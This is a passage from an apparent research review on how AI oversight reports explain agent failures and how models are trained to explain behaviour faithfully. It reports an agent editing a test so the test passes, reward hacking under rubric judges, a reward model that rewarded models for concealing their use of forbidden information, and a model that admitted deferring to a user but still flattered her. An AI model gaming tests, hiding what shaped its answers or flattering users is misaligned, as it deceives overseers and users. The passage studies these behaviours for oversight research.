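Two more statements would make Report 2 a good hypothesis. The first would label the cause as untested and predict that deleting the sentence will make edits rarer. The second would name a rival explanation, such as a habit from training, which predicts about as many edits without the sentence. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) calls for systems to offer at least two readings of ambiguous evidence that are not "mere rephrasings". The readings must differ in their conclusion, evidence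 or background assumptions. "It wanted the tests to pass" and "it put passing first" would count as one reading.

Report 1 needs less work. If its author replaced everything after "because" with "cause unknown", it would be an accurate description, and the reader would know that someone still had to find the cause.

### Costs and objections

Few researchers currently meet the standard in question 4. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders examine 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a state in the middle of a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

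Restoring a run can be difficult even in a simulation. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and test verdict in only 42 cases. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Even without the reset, the database and verdict matched in 66 cases, so most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text. But Liu and Lu replayed fixed code, and a live agent might react to a changed message.

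A team that compares rates over many complete runs, as in Report 3, needs more than one run per condition but does not need an exact replay. When Adeniji and colleagues repeated 432 questions with one model under identical settings meant to remove randomness, the model's answer changed between right and wrong on 8 per cent of them.

Some behaviour cannot be rerun, because the outside world has changed or the developer has withdrawn the model. Wang suggests looking for natural experiments in such cases, and the calculator study contains one. One model's accuracy was about 26 points lower in runs with a calculator fault than in runs without one. But runs that are going badly make more calls, and so meet more faults. Comparing runs only by whether the *first* call was faulty, which was random, reduced the gap to 8.4 points. If the logs contain no such random variation, the report should still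 count as a hypothesis, even if the incident was serious.

Where reruns are possible but expensive, a team can choose which claims to test. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a program that predicts from the log which events would have a large effect if replayed. On new kinds of run, its top five choices included about 93 per cent of those events. Starting with causes whose remedies are expensive, such as retraining, would also make sense.

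Another objection is that strict grading will make writers withhold useful guesses. Wang's separate credit for hypotheses largely answers this, provided teams do not treat "hypothesis" as a failing grade. An hour after an incident, a good hypothesis may be the best report anyone can write. The opposite risk is that writers label everything untested and list every possible cause. A team could discourage this by recording how often each writer's hypotheses survive testing.

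Writers may also learn the form of good answers without the content, especially if the writer is a model trained on its grades. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on answers that a judge had graded against checklists. When a weak judge graded answers to medical questions, three stronger judges all rejected 39 per cent of the newly awarded credits early in training and 65 per cent later. Across all the experiments, about a third of such errors gave credit for content that was missing or only implied, including cases where a claim lacked the required reasons. A judge could similarly pass a report on question 4 because the report mentions a test, without noticing that it gives no result.

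A better judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but judges with the checklist still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines for research on models' internals to be "guides, not doctrines". That warning also applies to the six questions, which nobody has yet tried on real graders. A practical safeguard is to rerun the agent to check a random sample of the causes that reports name, including those in reports that graders liked, because a report's wording does not affect how often the agent edits the test.

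## Can models be trained to explain rather than restate?

A model that writes oversight reports learns to write whatever its training rewards. Much of the evidence on how to reward explanations comes from models that explain their own behaviour, though a few systems learn to report on other things.

### Three training signals

The simplest training signal is imitation. Developers collect explanations and train the model to make them more probable. For a question *q* and an example explanation *E*, the model minimises −log *p*(*E* | *q*). This formula doesn't depend on whether *E* is true or gives a cause. If the examples mostly repeat the symptom, as Google's statement about late email did, the model learns to do the same.

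Another training signal is approval. A person or a judge model scores each explanation, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A restatement can score well because it is fluent and matches the log.

A third signal is whether the model correctly predicts measured results. Developers change something, record what happens, and reward the model if its answer or explanation predicted the result. A restatement adds no information to a description of the behaviour, so the model gets no more reward for it than for giving no explanation.

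| Signal | What raises the reward | How Report 1 would score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Resembling the example explanations | Well, if the examples also restate | Copying the style of evidence without having any |
| Approval | Convincing the reader or judge | Well, if it sounds plausible | Hiding what the judge would dislike |
| Prediction | Forecasting the effect of a change | No better than no explanation | Learning only the kinds of change used in training |

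Where the training target comes from matters more than the loss function. A model trained by imitation to write "yes, the answer would change" is still learning from a measured result if someone ran the experiment to get that "yes".

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths problems and a book containing the solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. A reward model, which stands in for a human judge during training, scored the responses. It gave higher scores to correct answers, but lower scores to correct responses that admitted using the book. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent.

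Some of that gain may have come from picking better working. But the researchers also trained models on the reward model's preferences, using this task and one about gender stereotypes. They then tested the models with and without the forbidden information. In seven of eight comparisons, the information affected the answers more after training than before, while acknowledgement of it rose by less or fell. The reward model received only the text, so it could not detect unacknowledged use of the information. The problem was smaller when the reward model's input also included whether the answer changed without the information.

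Some reward models may favour restatement directly. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that raise one reward model's scores without improving the answer. Their six candidates include repeating more of the user's details and saying the same thing at greater length. The sample was only 50 pairs of responses, and other reward models may differ.

A reward based on behaviour can fail too. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward that depended on how much a model's actions changed when its written reasoning was altered, but this did not measurably improve faithfulness. One likely reason is that a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it contained. The reward lacked a control with filler text, which is similar to using placebic explanations in a user study.

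### Planted hints and general questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do in an altered case. They planted a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted how the model would answer if the hint were removed. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then favoured the successful versions over the failed ones.

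In one example, training led a model to disclose its deference to the user but did not remove it. The user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her.

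The main score for hints was

G-mean = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On logic problems, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent with false alarms below 3 per cent, so the model had not simply learned to blame every hint.

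Hase and Potts also trained models on general questions without planted hints, where the altered case might ask for the least of something instead of the most. On these questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The reasoning became more useful on two of four datasets, but on the other two the model's answers had merely become easier to predict. The 35 and the 2 are on different scales, so their ratio means little. It is more telling that training on either kind of question did not carry over to the other. Training on planted hints also did not help much with hints *against* an answer, where the score rose from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of one.

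### Training on CHIVE's experiments

*Would this change your answer?* reports an attempt to train on more varied causes. Karvonen and his co-authors trained models on results from CHIVE, their system for finding causes by editing prompts. After giving an answer, a model read a description of an edit and had to say whether it would change the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points.

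Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 such questions from investigations by Claude Opus 4.6. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B was trained on 40,368 questions from its own investigations, so its gains could not have come from copying a stronger investigator.

Both models improved substantially on behaviours held out from training. Some of these behaviours came from a different source, an automated tool that puts models through scenarios designed to test their alignment. On every set, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same questions from the transcript. When the researchers restored the vaguer and less reliable claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus.

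The researchers also trained separate copies on CHIVE's written explanations, and tested the models from both kinds of training on planted hints that neither had included. One hint was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the others pointed to an answer in a quiz. The table shows how often each model attributed the answer to the hint, both when the hint had changed the answer and when it had not.

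| Question to the model | Model | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Quiz hint mattered | Quiz hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would removing the hint change your answer? | 8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | 8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| | 397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| | 397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Why did you give that answer? | 8B, untrained | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
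| | 8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| | 397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| | 397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, the small model always answered yes when asked whether a hint had changed its verdict. After training, it could tell fairly well which hints had done so, at least when the hints were users' opinions. The large model rarely answered yes before training, and even afterwards it missed 89 per cent of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict. It had become better at ranking the cases by probability than at deciding when to answer yes.

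The results for open explanations were mixed. The large model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 Opus 4.8 scored from the transcript. The small model's accuracy stayed at about 0.5. It attributed its answer to the hint much more often after training, but almost equally often whether or not the hint had mattered. Its explanations contained more causal claims but were no more accurate, so a check for restatement alone would have recorded an improvement.

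On held-out CHIVE cases, five other models predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. The untrained models' explanations did not help. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because they described specific edits and results that were often wrong.

This fits the difference between the two training signals. The yes-or-no training used measured outcomes as its targets, while the explanation training taught the model to imitate whole reports. Those reports listed supported causes, rejected causes and the rates from each experiment, which makes them far better examples than most incident reviews. But a model that imitates them will learn to quote experimental results even though it has run no experiments. The training never checked whether a cause the model named for a new case was right.

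Karvonen and his co-authors think their tests may understate what the models learned. The trained models did mention the true cause more often when a behaviour had a single clear trigger, although the same pipeline produced both the training data and that test.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain one narrow kind of cause can work well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a planted hint would change its answer to a quiz question, and what the new answer would be. The model got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, up from 8.9 per cent before training. It also learned to predict the effects of changes to its own activations, and 64 per cent of those predictions were exactly right.

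Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so that the measured results describe an earlier version of the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this matters less than one would expect. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised drift from that behaviour, but some drift still occurred. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for quiz hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better.

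The effect extended to behaviour the model learned later. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5 per cent of the time for these questions and 79.8 per cent for nonsense questions it had never seen. This suggests that a developer might not need new explanation data after every round of training.

Guo and colleagues are less sure why this happens. They propose that the training explanations must agree with the model's current behaviour often enough for the effect to occur. With random errors in the explanations, the effect disappeared once agreement fell to 60 per cent. But it persisted when they used explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. Accuracy then fell from 88 to 69 per cent. They also report evidence against their proposal from varying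 the learning rate. Each model was trained on only one kind of task, so it is unclear whether broader training would have the same effect.

### Do models know something about themselves that others cannot?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. You know that you are hungry without having to infer it from your face or words, as others must. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to language models and gives an example of a correct self-report that does not show privileged access. A model can correctly report its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, but another model can infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

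The standard test, which comes from *Looking Inward* (2024) by Felix Binder and colleagues, trains two models on identical data about one of them. If the model that the data describes has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other does. Studies that use this comparison disagree:

- **For:** Binder and colleagues' model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model could, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen and got 58.1 per cent of the hint questions right, far below Qwen's 83.4.
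- **Against:** Karvonen and his co-authors used the same two models with CHIVE's more varied questions. Each trained on 23,944 questions about itself or about the other, and in both directions the outsider did as well. They also note that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access with planted hints.

Karvonen and his co-authors offer two explanations. The effect may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits. A model learns those habits quickly when every question concerns one kind of hint, but CHIVE's questions are so varied that both models may still have been learning them when training ended.

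A third possibility is that the advantage comes from resemblance. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better than another model does just because the two differ in their data or design. One result from Li and colleagues supports this. When models learned to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, its predecessor Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the less similar Qwen3-8B did worse.

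*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that in some earlier experiments where models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. Guo and colleagues' result is harder to explain by the input alone, because the model followed changes that its training explanations did not describe. They call this a different form of privileged access from the one the standard test measures.

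A self-report may also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report how active one of their own neurons was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, the reports often failed to reflect the change, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other signals.

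Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by training on interventions as well. They set the neuron's activity *a* to a random value *v* and rewarded the model for reporting *v*, so its report had to depend on do(*a* = *v*) and not just on what usually accompanies *a*. These models also did better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but not on neurons left out of training.

The lack of privileged access would be partly good news for oversight reports. If another model can learn to predict an agent as well as the agent predicts itself, a team can train that model to write the reports without relying on the agent's account of itself.

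### Training a model to report on another

Two systems already train a separate diagnostician using changes whose effects were measured. One of them, *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive error in failed runs by groups of agents. For failed runs, another model went through the steps in order, replacing one action at a time, until a replay succeeded. For successful runs, the researchers inserted a fault and kept the cases in which the run then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 runs in which the agent and step responsible for the failure were known.

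The trained model beat much larger models of the time at locating errors, and its feedback improved other agent systems' performance by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent. But the reward depends only on which agent and step the model names, not on the written reason, so a model could name the right step and then restate what happened there.

The replays may also have mislabelled some runs, since the procedure stops at the first success and does not replay the original action as a control. If each replay has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, the search would stop too early in about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵) of runs where the real error is at step 6.

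RewardExplainer comes closer to training a model to write the causal sentence itself. It explains why a reward model scores one response above another by naming features of the text, such as a direct answer at the start. To test a feature, another model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Training then favours passing features over plausible ones that fail.

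The system first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations and then trains on measured results, so He and colleagues could compare these two of the signals directly. In one set of tests, GPT-4o's features passed 35.6 per cent of the time, and those of a small model that imitated it passed 32.3 per cent of the time. Training on measured results raised the small model's rate to 48.4 per cent. This training helped in all nine combinations of explainer and reward model, but more than half of the named features still failed in each one.

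Reward models are unusually easy to test this way because they give a score immediately, whereas an agent has to be run again. Canale and Soulis' replay benchmark could supply rewards for diagnoses of agents, but it scores only the replacement action, not the one-to-three-sentence diagnosis that accompanies it. None of these three systems rewards a full report on an agent for stating a cause that holds up when tested. Training on a rubric would cover the whole report, but the reward would again depend on a judge's approval.

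### Naming a cause without a prompt

In most of these experiments, the question already includes the suspected cause. Li, Guo and their colleagues ask what would happen without a particular hint, and CHIVE's questions describe a particular edit. An oversight report has to answer a question like "why did the agent edit the test?", which doesn't suggest a cause.

After training, the small model in the CHIVE experiments could usually tell whether a user's opinion had affected its answer when asked directly, but not when asked why it had answered as it did. The copies given the two questions had been trained on different targets, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference. The large model was no less accurate on the open question (0.68, against 0.64 on the direct one), probably because a short prompt with a planted hint contains little else that could explain the answer.

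Asking about every possible cause in turn does not solve the problem. Suppose one of 200 sentences in an agent's instructions caused an edit, and a model judges sentences as well as the small model judged opinions. It would have an 82 per cent chance of recognising the cause, but would also wrongly identify about 18 of the other 199 sentences as causes. The true number might be lower, because many irrelevant sentences would be easier to dismiss than a planted hint, but a report with even five false causes would still be poor.

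Karvonen and his co-authors expect that a leading model can usually include a roughly correct cause among its first 10 to 100 guesses, so they think the skill most worth improving is picking the right one. A team could have one model list possible causes and a trained predictor rank them, then rerun the agent, removing each of the top few in turn. In the coding example, the sentence about green tests would only need to rank near the top for a rerun to reveal its effect.
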